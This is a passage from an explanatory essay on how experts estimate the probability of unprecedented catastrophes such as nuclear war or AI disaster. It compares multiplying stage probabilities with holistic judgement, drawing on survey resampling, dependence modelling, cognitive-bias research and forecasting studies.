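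Froolow thought that multiplying the averages hid how much people disagreed, so Froolow used a computer to pick one respondent's answer at random for each stage, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and Froolow's headline estimate, an average taken on the odds scale, was 1.6 percent. Single low answers produced many of the low results. For example, four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and the sixth answer can't raise that product because it can't exceed 100 percent.

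This spread is useful to know, but it doesn't by itself make the danger smaller. If each of the 5,000 results is equally likely to be the true risk, then by the law of total probability the overall risk is their ordinary mean, about 9.6 percent. Because the computer drew the six answers independently, that mean equals the product of the ordinary means at each stage, apart from sampling error. The earlier figure of 18.7 percent was higher because Froolow had calculated the average for each stage on the odds scale too, which gives more weight to answers close to certainty.

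The comment criticised the independent draws, which combine one person's view of the first stage with another's view of the second and so treat the respondents' errors as unrelated. Froolow called this the strongest argument against using the method for AI risk, but thought the conclusion still held. The respondents' answers were correlated more than chance would produce, though mostly in the stage about how hard it is to build AI systems that do what their makers intend. Merging the stages that seemed hardest to separate didn't change the general pattern. Froolow also preferred a low figure for the two advisers, because averaging their totals almost ignores how extreme the optimist's one in a million is. That is true, but it isn't obviously a fault, because if there is an even chance that the pessimist is right, the danger is close to even, however confident the optimist is.

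Another reader suggested a direct test: multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the random mixtures. When Froolow did this, the average on the scale of odds rose from 1.6 to 2.3 percent, and the ordinary mean from 9.6 to 17.3 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because some answers were missing. Froolow thought the change was neither clearly small enough to ignore nor clearly large enough to invalidate the method, but was inclined to think an argument about orders of magnitude could still hold. That is reasonable for the average on the scale of odds, but the ordinary mean nearly doubled without any respondent changing an answer.

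However, it isn't always right to keep each person's answers together. If the answers are correlated because people carry one reasoning error from stage to stage, mixing answers from different people may remove some of that error. But if they are correlated because the stages really do become easier or harder together, mixing removes a real dependence. We can't tell from the survey which is the case.

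### Ways of writing dependence down

Analysts have several tools for including dependence in a model, and each requires something different from the expert. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of arrows between factors, like those in the previous section, with a table of probabilities for each factor. A factor's *parents* are the factors whose arrows lead directly to it, and its table gives its probability for every combination of their values. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cyber attack whose risk depends on the AI model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's vulnerability. If each of these is high or low, the expert has to give eight probabilities. A factor with k such parents needs 2^k, so ten parents need 1,024.

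Networks can represent both sorts of dependence. A flood that threatens both safety devices becomes a parent of both. In the six-stage example, the question of which adviser is right becomes a parent of all six stages, and the network then gives 47 percent. Leaving out that parent gives 2.6 percent. Touzet and colleagues value networks because they make assumptions explicit, but warn that the arrangement of arrows is a strong assumption and hard to validate. An expert who fills in every table carefully may still get the danger badly wrong by omitting one arrow.

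The *noisy-OR* rule makes the tables shorter. It assumes that each cause can produce the effect on its own and that the causes act independently. The expert gives one probability per cause, and the effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. If three causes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance of the effect when all three are present is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. For ten causes, the expert gives ten numbers instead of 1,024, or eleven if the effect can also occur without any of them.

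Noisy-OR works badly when causes are dangerous only in combination. If losing either of a plant's two safety devices alone causes no accident, an expert would correctly give each loss a zero probability of causing one. Noisy-OR then gives zero for losing both, when the true probability may be close to one. Catastrophes that require several safeguards to fail have this structure, so an analyst who uses noisy-OR for them can leave the danger under study out of the estimate.

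Some factors are quantities, such as the height of a flood or the size of a financial loss. For these, analysts often use a *copula*, which describes how the ranks of two quantities are related, regardless of how large either tends to be. The expert describes each quantity separately and then says how strongly they are related. For example, an analyst can ask how often, in two randomly chosen years, the year with the higher flood would also have the stronger wind. If the quantities were unrelated, the answer would be half the time.

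That one answer isn't enough to choose a copula. The table compares two common types, the Gaussian and the Gumbel. In both, if you compare two years, the one with the higher flood has the stronger wind three times out of four.

| If the flood is among the | Chance that the wind is equally extreme, Gaussian copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|
| highest 1 in 10 | 47% | 62% |
| highest 1 in 100 | 27% | 59% |
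| highest 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 59% |

The two are fairly close in ordinary bad years but differ by a factor of nearly six in the worst ones. Statisticians call the tendency of extreme values to occur together *tail dependence*. Overlooking it is the main danger in using copulas for catastrophes, because a Gaussian copula has none unless the two quantities are perfectly correlated. Under a Gaussian copula, the chance that one quantity is extreme when the other is falls towards zero as the extremes become rarer. An expert whose experience comes from ordinary years cannot tell the two types of copula apart, and an analyst who picks the Gaussian for convenience has made an important judgement without consulting the expert. Touzet and colleagues also list the difficulty of choosing a suitable copula and the advanced mathematics as the method's main drawbacks.

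A *vine* extends the method to more than two quantities by building the joint distribution out of pairs. For three quantities, the analyst might link A to B and B to C, and then specify how A and C are related when B is known. Three quantities need three such links, and ten need 45. This avoids a common cause of incoherence, which is that people who estimate all three correlations separately may give impossible combinations. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can't be lower than 0.62. In a vine, any answer about how A and C are related when B is known is coherent, but the question is harder to answer. If A is the flood, B the wind and C the damage, the expert has to imagine holding the wind constant and say how the flood and the damage would still be related. To save further questions, analysts usually assume that this relation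 is the same at every wind speed.

### Which questions experts can answer

*Assessing Dependence* (Robert Clemen, Gregory Fischer and Robert Winkler, 2000) is the best-known test of how to ask people about dependence. Its two experiments compared six methods, including asking for a correlation directly and asking for joint or conditional probabilities from which the researchers could calculate one. Asking directly gave the most accurate and least variable answers, and participants found it the least difficult. Experience with the quantities, training in a method, and averaging one person's answers from several methods each helped somewhat.

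People gave incoherent answers to some of the indirect questions. For example, if we ask how often two quantities are both above their medians, any answer over 50 percent is impossible, because each is above its median only half the time. This is the upper Fréchet bound again, and people don't naturally check their answers against it. A correlation between two quantities can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so a single answer in that range rarely causes this problem.

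These results are encouraging for moderate relations between familiar quantities, but less so for rare events, where a correlation poorly conveys how much dependence raises the risk. The two safety devices with a β of 10 percent have a correlation of only 0.1. Most people would call that weak, and an expert might well round it to zero, which would make the accident seem a hundred times less likely than it is. The conditional probability is much easier to interpret. If one device has failed, there is about a 10 percent chance that the other has failed too, compared with 0.1 percent in general. For rare events it therefore seems better to ask experts for the conditional probability, even though people in the experiments were better at estimating correlations.

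People judge conditional probabilities more readily from cause to effect than from effect to cause. In a study published in 1980, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether it is more likely that a girl has blue eyes if her mother has them, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter has them. The two are equally likely if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Many people saw this, but most of the others chose the first. An analyst can avoid some of this bias by asking about each stage given the ones that causally precede it, as the chain rule allows.

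Dependence is also harder to estimate when there are more conditions. The oil company in the previous section was willing to judge how pairs of wells were related, but not how several were related at once. Experts on a catastrophe would have the same difficulty much sooner, because they have never seen most of the combinations they would have to judge.

In 2017, Christoph Werner, Tim Bedford, Roger Cooke, Anca Hanea and Oswaldo Morales-Nápoles reviewed the research on eliciting dependence. They found extensive guidance on asking experts about one uncertain quantity, but very little on asking how several quantities are related. They think the best form of question depends on the model that will use the answer, how much work the experts can do, and whether the answers will be coherent, and these considerations can conflict. Morales-Nápoles has also worked on scoring experts' judgements of dependence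 against measured data, so that analysts can give more weight to the experts who score well.

Where no data exist for such a score, experts can still look for sources of dependence, as engineers do. The IAEA recommends checking what components have in common, including their design, location, maker, environment and maintenance, before assigning any number. An expert who can't say whether β is 1 or 10 percent may still know that the same team services both devices, which is reason enough not to multiply their failure probabilities as if they were independent. Experts can do the same for the stages of a war or an AI catastrophe, where one government, one deadline or one mistaken belief may affect several stages at once. This can reveal a dependence missing from the model, but not how large the resulting conditional probability should be.

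## Why do the two judgements disagree, and which is more accurate?

The two judgements can differ even when the expert allows correctly for dependence between the factors, because people make different mistakes when they judge a danger as a whole and when they judge its parts. Neither method is always more accurate. In tests with known answers, splitting up the question helped most with quantities that are hard to picture but have familiar parts. With probabilities, splitting up the question makes people's answers more consistent, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate is weak.

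### Vivid stories and overall judgements

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would both happen that year. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because a suspension can happen with or without an invasion. But the average estimate was 0.14 percent for a suspension and 0.47 percent for both events.

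Tversky and Kahneman published this result in 1983 and named the error the *conjunction fallacy*. Their best-known example describes Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about discrimination as a student. About 85 percent of the students they asked thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Critics have objected that people may take "bank teller" here to mean one who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer isn't a mistake. Wording does affect how often people make the error. In a question about heart attacks, about 65 percent made it when estimating percentages, but only about 25 percent did when estimating how many people out of 100 fitted each description. The critics' objection is weaker against the Istanbul result, because each analyst saw only one of the two outcomes.

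The two averages show only that at least one of them was wrong. An invasion of Poland supplies a reason for breaking off relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. People often conclude that a vivid story makes a danger seem likelier than it is, but the analysts who said 0.14 percent may have underestimated the danger because they didn't think of an invasion or any other trigger.

People also judge an event likelier when they can easily recall or imagine examples of it, which psychologists call *availability*. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe studies in which Americans estimated how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. Participants thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which actually killed about eleven times as many. Coverage in two newspapers from opposite coasts was similarly biased. They printed about three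 times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost a hundred times as many people. The estimates followed the newspaper coverage closely even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. Slovic and colleagues add that what people care about could also influence what newspapers print.

Availability can raise or lower the estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe. Slovic and colleagues think that merely discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, when scientists raised hypothetical dangers and later regretted the alarm that followed. But they also cite a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst possible. An expert may overestimate the danger of a nuclear war after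 reading a detailed account of one, or underestimate it because there has never been one.

The form of the question can matter even more. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, two groups each made a single overall judgement of how deadly heart attacks are. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 patients die, and the other estimated how many survive for each one who dies. Converted to deaths per 100,000, the typical answers were about 13,000 and 131, a hundredfold difference. The true figure was 16,250.

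### How the list changes the answer

A component estimate depends on how the analyst describes the parts. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. In their theory, each description has some amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If A is the description of a danger and B is the description of the alternative, the judged probability of A is

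P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Replacing a general description with a list of its cases usually increases the total support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more prominent. This is called *unpacking*. Suppose that "a major war" has a support of 2 and "no major war" has 8, so the judged probability of war is 20 percent. If the analyst instead lists a war in Europe, one in Asia and one elsewhere, and each has a support of 1, the total for war rises to 3 and the probability to 27 percent. Listing the reasons why a war might not happen has the opposite effect. If that raises the support for peace from 8 to 12, the judged probability of war falls to 14 percent.

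In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students judged that 58 percent of American deaths were due to natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average answers were 22, 18 and 33 percent, which add up to 73. These three categories cover all natural causes without overlapping, so the two totals should have been the same. An analyst who adds up experts' estimates for separate causes of a catastrophe could likewise get a higher figure than the same experts would give for the catastrophe as a whole, even with no new information.

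A list can also lead people to overlook whatever it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Some college students saw this version, and others saw one of two shorter versions, each missing three of the named branches. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

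Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have added their share to "all other problems". The table compares the share people gave "all other problems" with the share it should have had, based on the answers of similar people who saw the full diagram.

| Who answered | Branches missing | Share for "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 7.8% | – |
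| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about fifteen years of experience on average, but Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics made about 40 percent of the necessary adjustment and the students about 16 percent. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still made less than half of the necessary adjustment.

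Some people may have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included everything important. This assumption would cause the same error with a diagram of reactor accidents or routes to war, where the analyst may not know what is missing. An expert therefore has a legitimate reason to raise the overall figure to allow for unlisted routes.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures from all causes together to be less likely than people who saw the full one did. So a list of factors can affect a holistic judgement too. If an expert studies a risk model and then gives an overall figure close to the model's, the two may agree only because the expert overlooked the same things as the modeller.

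### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that breaking a prediction into many stages usually makes the estimated probability too low. The online encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, on Arbital, illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him at best a 50 percent chance of passing each. Six 50 percent chances multiply to 1.6 percent, and Silver put Trump's chance at 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, but betting on prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 percent.

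This suggests that Silver's numbers for the last two stages were too low, though it doesn't show that 2 percent was a bad forecast, because candidates with a 2 percent chance sometimes win. If his numbers for the first four stages were right and Trump had a 75 percent chance of getting through both of the last two, Trump's chance at the start would have been 4.7 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair to Silver, since market prices in March also reflected how large Trump's victories had been and which rivals had dropped out.

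Arbital's entry gives several reasons why such estimates come out low. One is that people fail to condition the later stages on the earlier ones. If Trump passes four stages that Silver expected him to fail half the time, Silver's view of the election is probably wrong in some way that also affects the fifth. The two advisers in the previous section are another example, since each stage that happened was a reason to trust the pessimist more. Even people who know this tend to change their minds too little when they imagine the earlier stages happening, because imagining a surprising event is less persuasive than seeing it.

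People also avoid probabilities close to 1. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten stages, and each has a 97 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The catastrophe then has a 74 percent chance. An expert who is uneasy about saying 97 percent and says 90 percent at each stage gets 35 percent, so an error of seven percentage points per stage more than halves the answer.

Caution about probabilities close to 1 is often justified. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 percent of the time, and at a million to 1, only 90 percent. A forecaster who has learned from such results to distrust estimates as high as 97 percent will do better on most single questions, but worse on a chain of events whose later stages are almost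 certain once the earlier ones have happened.

Some stages may also be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a contest at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates in the fifth. And anyone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages. Support theory suggests that adding stages also lowers the estimates of people who have no such motive. When a catastrophe needs every stage, each stage is another point at which it could fail to happen, so adding one unpacks the alternative and makes the catastrophe seem less likely.

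Yudkowsky concludes that people shouldn't use the method at all. But the chain rule is a theorem, so the product is correct whenever the conditional probabilities are correct and the chain covers every route. Someone who dismisses a low product as a fallacy without saying which number is too low or which route is missing can dismiss a correct estimate of an unlikely event in the same way, and so protect any conclusion from calculation.

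Jeff Kaufman defended the method in more detail in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) an "egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages. For example, he thought it unlikely that reviving someone as a computer simulation would be too expensive, because a society that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers. He had considered other routes, but put the chance of reviving a frozen body directly below 0.1 percent. He also said he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the estimate would have to be for him to sign up.

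Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages fully enough, and saw this as a reason to trust such estimates less. He also described a mistake in his first version, which had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave cryonics a 75 percent chance of failing for unspecified reasons. This looks like an effect of unpacking, and Kaufman says he had fixed it by a later version.

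Kaufman also pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, and that it would take many more to learn whether the method usually helps or hurts. He noted that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating how many visitors will complete each step towards a purchase, and do better than if they guessed the overall rate. But a business can count how many people complete each step, so its success doesn't show that the method works when every number is a guess. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a later forum post, argues that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, and states 75 percent confidence in its claims. Joseph Carlsmith's six-stage estimate of AI risk has met the same objection.

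The opposite mistake occurs when any one of several routes is enough to cause the catastrophe. If ten independent routes each have a 3 percent chance of causing it, the chance that at least one does is 26 percent. An expert who avoids very small numbers and gives each route 10 percent instead gets 65 percent. People seldom do this calculation, but they often argue that a danger is likely because it could happen in so many ways, and that argument has the same weakness.

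Reluctance to use extreme numbers therefore makes probability estimates too low for long chains of stages and too high for long lists of alternatives. An analyst can check for this by asking for the probability of avoiding the catastrophe as well as of suffering it, or by merging some of the stages and asking again. If the answer changes a lot, the way the analyst divided the question is affecting it.

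### Both judgements from the same people

Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, had the same people judge events both as a whole and in parts. The participants were 96 people, most of them employed, who came to a laboratory in Spain in April 2019. They judged whether, within thirty days, the British prime minister Theresa May would call an election, whether the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. Their pay depended partly on the accuracy of their forecasts.

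For each decision, participants first estimated the probability that the person would act. They then gave the lowest chance of success at which they thought the person would act, and estimated the chance of success themselves. Finally, they answered the original question again. If participants thought that May would call an election if she had at least a 60 percent chance of winning, and put her chance at 70 percent, Gomez and colleagues expected them to think an election more likely than not.

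About 30 percent of the 288 initial judgements failed this test, and nearly 64 percent of participants failed it at least once. Failing it is slightly different from the incoherence described earlier, because the test also assumes that people act when their chance of success is high enough. A participant who believed that May wanted to hold an election and would win it, but doubted that she would call it within thirty days, would fail the test without breaking any law of probability.

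When Gomez and colleagues repeated the question after participants had thought about the parts, about 70 percent kept their first answers. Revision made 12.8 percent of the inconsistent judgements consistent and 3.5 percent of the consistent ones inconsistent.

Gomez and colleagues also measured accuracy, using the *Brier score*. For a single event, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers used four formulas to calculate a forecast from each participant's answers about the parts. The simplest gives 100 percent whenever the estimated chance of success is above the required chance, and zero whenever it is below. It was less accurate than the participants' direct judgements, but the other three formulas,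 which give less extreme answers, were more accurate.

The improvement may have little to do with the component estimates. In the election example, with a 70 percent chance of winning and a required chance of 60 percent, one of the three successful formulas gives 52.5 percent. Its results always fall between about 27 and 73 percent, whatever the participant's estimates. Poor forecasters who give extreme answers would score better with almost any method that moved their answers towards 50 percent. Two other findings by Gomez and colleagues fit this explanation. The formulas helped the worst forecasters and harmed the best, and about half of the calculated forecasts still scored worse than a constant 50 percent. A fairer test would also have moved the direct judgements towards 50 percent.

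Two results are more encouraging. Participants who changed their overall judgement after considering the parts improved their Brier score by an average of 0.05. When Gomez and colleagues averaged the calculated forecasts of only the participants who had been consistent on all three questions, the averaged forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, better than always saying 50 percent. But all the scores depend on just three events, so these differences might not hold for other questions.

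### Accuracy when the answer is known

Researchers have tested decomposition more thoroughly on quantities they could look up. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States had produced in 1969. Some guessed the answer directly. Others estimated quantities such as the population, the percentage who smoked and how much each smoker used, and the researchers calculated a total from these estimates. The correct answer was 1.8 billion pounds. In one group, the typical direct answer was wrong by a factor of 103 and the typical calculated answer by a factor of 2.1.

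The researchers made thirteen such comparisons across three groups of students and five questions. The calculated answers were clearly more accurate in nine comparisons and slightly less accurate in one. Calculation helped least on the easiest question, the number of American families, where typical answers were wrong by a factor of about 1.3 with either method. It helped most on the hardest question, the number of postcards schoolchildren had sent to a radio contest, although even the calculated answers were wrong by factors of 148 and 185.

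Later work found more cases where decomposition made estimates less accurate. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested 280 people on ten questions. They expected decomposition to help only when the answer was both uncertain and a very large number. The table gives some of their results.

| Quantity | True value | Typical error, direct estimate | Typical error, from parts |
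|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | factor of 93 | factor of 1.9 |
| World wheat production per year | 4.2 billion bushels | factor of 46 | factor of 6.9 |
| Area of the US | 3.5 million square miles | factor of 34 | factor of 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | factor of 7.8 | factor of 11 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | factor of 4.9 | factor of 47 |
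| US presidents so far | 41 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.4 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six very large numbers, although only three of the improvements were statistically clear. It made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller numbers. On the Argentine question, for example, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so splitting the question replaced one bad guess with the product of several. In his 2001 review of this research, Donald MacGregor similarly advised decomposing when uncertainty is high and estimating directly otherwise.

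MacGregor and Armstrong add two conditions to high uncertainty about the whole. People should know the parts better than the whole, and the errors in the parts shouldn't have a strong positive correlation. If two numbers are both 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. A catastrophe is hard to estimate as a whole, and its probability may be extremely small, which makes it hard to picture, just as very large numbers are. But experts may know no more about its stages than about the total, and the previous section gave reasons to expect their errors about the stages to be correlated.

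In 1988, H. V. Ravinder, Don Kleinmuntz and James Dyer treated each answer as the expert's underlying belief plus a random error, and worked out mathematically how these errors affect the calculated probability. When the law of total probability combines several cases, the errors partly average out. Suppose an expert judges the danger of war under each of four equally likely governments, with a typical error of 8 percentage points in each judgement. The combined figure has a typical error of 4 points if the errors are unrelated, but 8 points if they are all the same.

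Multiplying the stages of a chain doesn't average out their errors in this way. If each of six stages has a typical error of 10 percent of its value and the errors are unrelated, the product has a typical error of about 25 percent. If every stage is 10 percent too low, the product is 47 percent too low. So the accuracy of the result depends on whether an analyst splits a danger into alternative cases or successive stages, even if the experts judge both equally well. The individual errors may also be large. According to a University of Illinois summary of Kleinmuntz's research, people's judgements of uncertainty are extremely sensitive to how the analyst asks for them.

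Ravinder and colleagues analysed how far an answer strays from the expert's own belief, but an expert can be very consistent about a false belief. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, found little research on whether calculated probabilities are better calibrated than direct ones. In a 1988 study by Wright and others, forecasts calculated from marginal and conditional probabilities were more coherent by construction, but no better calibrated than direct forecasts of the same events. People whose probabilities were more coherent weren't better calibrated either, and a 1994 study gave the same result. If an expert's estimates of the parts are consistently biased, the calculated total will be biased too.

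### Formulas and experts

The strongest evidence against relying on overall impressions comes from a different comparison, in which an expert and a formula make predictions from the same information, such as a patient's test results or a job applicant's scores. Psychologists call the expert's method *clinical* and the formula's *mechanical*. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies, mostly on health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent.

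In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues did a similar analysis for hiring and university admissions. Predictions of job performance correlated at about 0.44 with later results when a formula combined the information and about 0.28 when experts combined it, even though some of the experts knew the jobs and organisations well.

The two judgements disagree partly because experts apply their own knowledge inconsistently. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg used data on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their answers to a personality test. For each psychologist, he built a formula that imitated how they usually weighed the answers. The formulas were usually a little more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because a formula weighs the same evidence the same way every time.

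This is a good reason to let a computer do the multiplication after an expert has estimated the parts. But it doesn't show that a component estimate of a catastrophe is more accurate than a holistic one. The formulas in most of these studies used weights that researchers had fitted to past cases, and there are no past AI takeovers to fit weights to. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula without fitted weights, which counts every piece of information equally, often predicts better than an expert. Such a formula can rank applicants, but turning the ranking into probabilities requires data on how often applicants with a given score succeed. A similar formula might show which of two crises is more dangerous, but not whether either has a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of ending in war.

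### What carries over to a catastrophe without precedent

Weather forecasters are among the few groups of experts whose probabilities are consistently well calibrated. Wright and colleagues attribute this partly to how much information they have and their practice in stating probabilities, but above all to regular feedback on their forecasts. Experience alone isn't enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but one study found them no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occur, perhaps because they had no reason to notice.

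Experts on unprecedented catastrophes get no such feedback on their overall estimates, and acting on an estimate can hide whether it was right. If a government thinks a crisis is likely to lead to war and backs down, the peace that follows doesn't show whether there would otherwise have been a war. Wright and colleagues reviewed nine studies comparing experts' and lay people's judgements of risk, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. Knowing how a weapon or a reactor works doesn't necessarily make someone good at estimating how often it will cause a disaster.

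The successes of decomposition also depended on facts the participants already knew. The calculations for tobacco and postcards both began with the size of a population, which most students could estimate fairly well. Forecasters rarely have a comparable starting point for the first stage of a war or an AI catastrophe. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner think that breaking questions into parts is a key reason the best forecasters succeed in geopolitical tournaments. But those forecasters also practise, revise their answers and see their scores, so their success doesn't show how much decomposition contributed.

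Other findings carry over better. Multiplication is just as reliable for a catastrophe as for tobacco, and experts are likely to still overlook branches and avoid extreme numbers, since neither problem depends on the subject being ordinary. When experts can't learn from outcomes, Wright and colleagues think the most an analyst can do is make sure the experts' probabilities are coherent. They suggest letting experts divide the question however they find natural. In a test by Armstrong and colleagues, students who divided two questions themselves did worse than students given a ready-made division, but each group had only eleven people, so the difference could easily have been chance.

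One advantage of component estimates is that some of the components occur often enough for us to check forecasts of them. For example, we can score forecasts of when international crises will begin, and give more weight to the forecasters who do well. But a good record at predicting crises is only weak evidence that a forecaster can judge how likely a crisis is to end in the use of a nuclear weapon.

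## What does a holistic judgement of danger express?

Suppose the calculated chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, but an expert who has studied the calculation still says 10 percent. The expert may be allowing for mistakes in the calculation or for routes to catastrophe that it leaves out, which would make the 10 percent an ordinary probability. But the expert may instead be describing how strong the case for worry is, or may have only a vague sense of the danger and have said 10 percent because someone asked for a number. How an analyst can use the figure depends on which of these is true.

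### An allowance for mistakes in the calculation

A calculated risk is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The law of total probability then gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability of catastrophe. This is a thousand times the report's figure, which therefore hardly affects the total. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report was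 wrong.

Serious flaws are probably more common than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, and the explosion was about two to four times as powerful as they predicted.

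Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A 1999 study considered whether an American collider, the RHIC, might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of it. Its argument, of about thirty steps, put the risk below two in a billion per year. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance that such an argument fails. In 2005, when the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

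The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was that it would create a black hole. A disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues called these numbers illustrative, but they saw no good grounds for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report shouldn't settle whether the LHC was safe. The LHC has since run for years without disaster, but that would be almost as likely with a risk of one in a million as with a risk of one in a billion.

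One objection is that a flaw in the argument might have made the calculated danger too high. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. That is a good reply for colliders, although when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, their new limit of one in a trillion per year was lower than the old one. The reply doesn't work for a calculation that gives 10 percent, because a mistake could easily have made that figure either too high or too low. Estimates for nuclear war and AI are often in that range, so the formula alone doesn't justify an expert in giving a higher one.

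It is harder to tell whether an expert's unease measures the second term or whether the term is just chosen to match the unease. An expert who puts the danger at 10 percent when the calculation gives 1 percent must think there is at least a 9 percent chance that the calculation is flawed, because a smaller chance couldn't account for the difference even if a flaw made catastrophe certain. Above that minimum, many pairs of probabilities fit. For example, a 10 percent chance of a flaw requires a 91 percent chance of catastrophe given a flaw, while a 50 percent chance of a flaw requires only 19 percent. An analyst who picks one of these pairs because it gives 10 percent makes the two judgements agree without learning whether the expert is right.

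The analyst needs separate evidence to measure the second term. The record of similar arguments gives a rough idea of how often they fail. The analyst can estimate P(X|not A) roughly by asking what the expert would think of the danger if nobody had made the calculation. If the expert's figure includes an allowance for error, it should fall when an independent team confirms the calculation by a different method. If the expert still says 10 percent, the figure probably wasn't such an allowance. There is some reason to think that these allowances are informative but too small, since the mechanics who saw an incomplete diagram of starting failures made less than half the necessary adjustment.

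The analyst also has to know which term in the formula the expert's number represents. If the 10 percent already takes the calculation into account, it is P(X), and the formula is unnecessary. If the expert arrived at it without seeing the calculation, it may be closer to P(X|not A). With a 20 percent chance of a flaw, the overall risk is then 0.8 × 1 percent + 0.2 × 10 percent, or 2.8 percent.

### A judgement of how strong the case is

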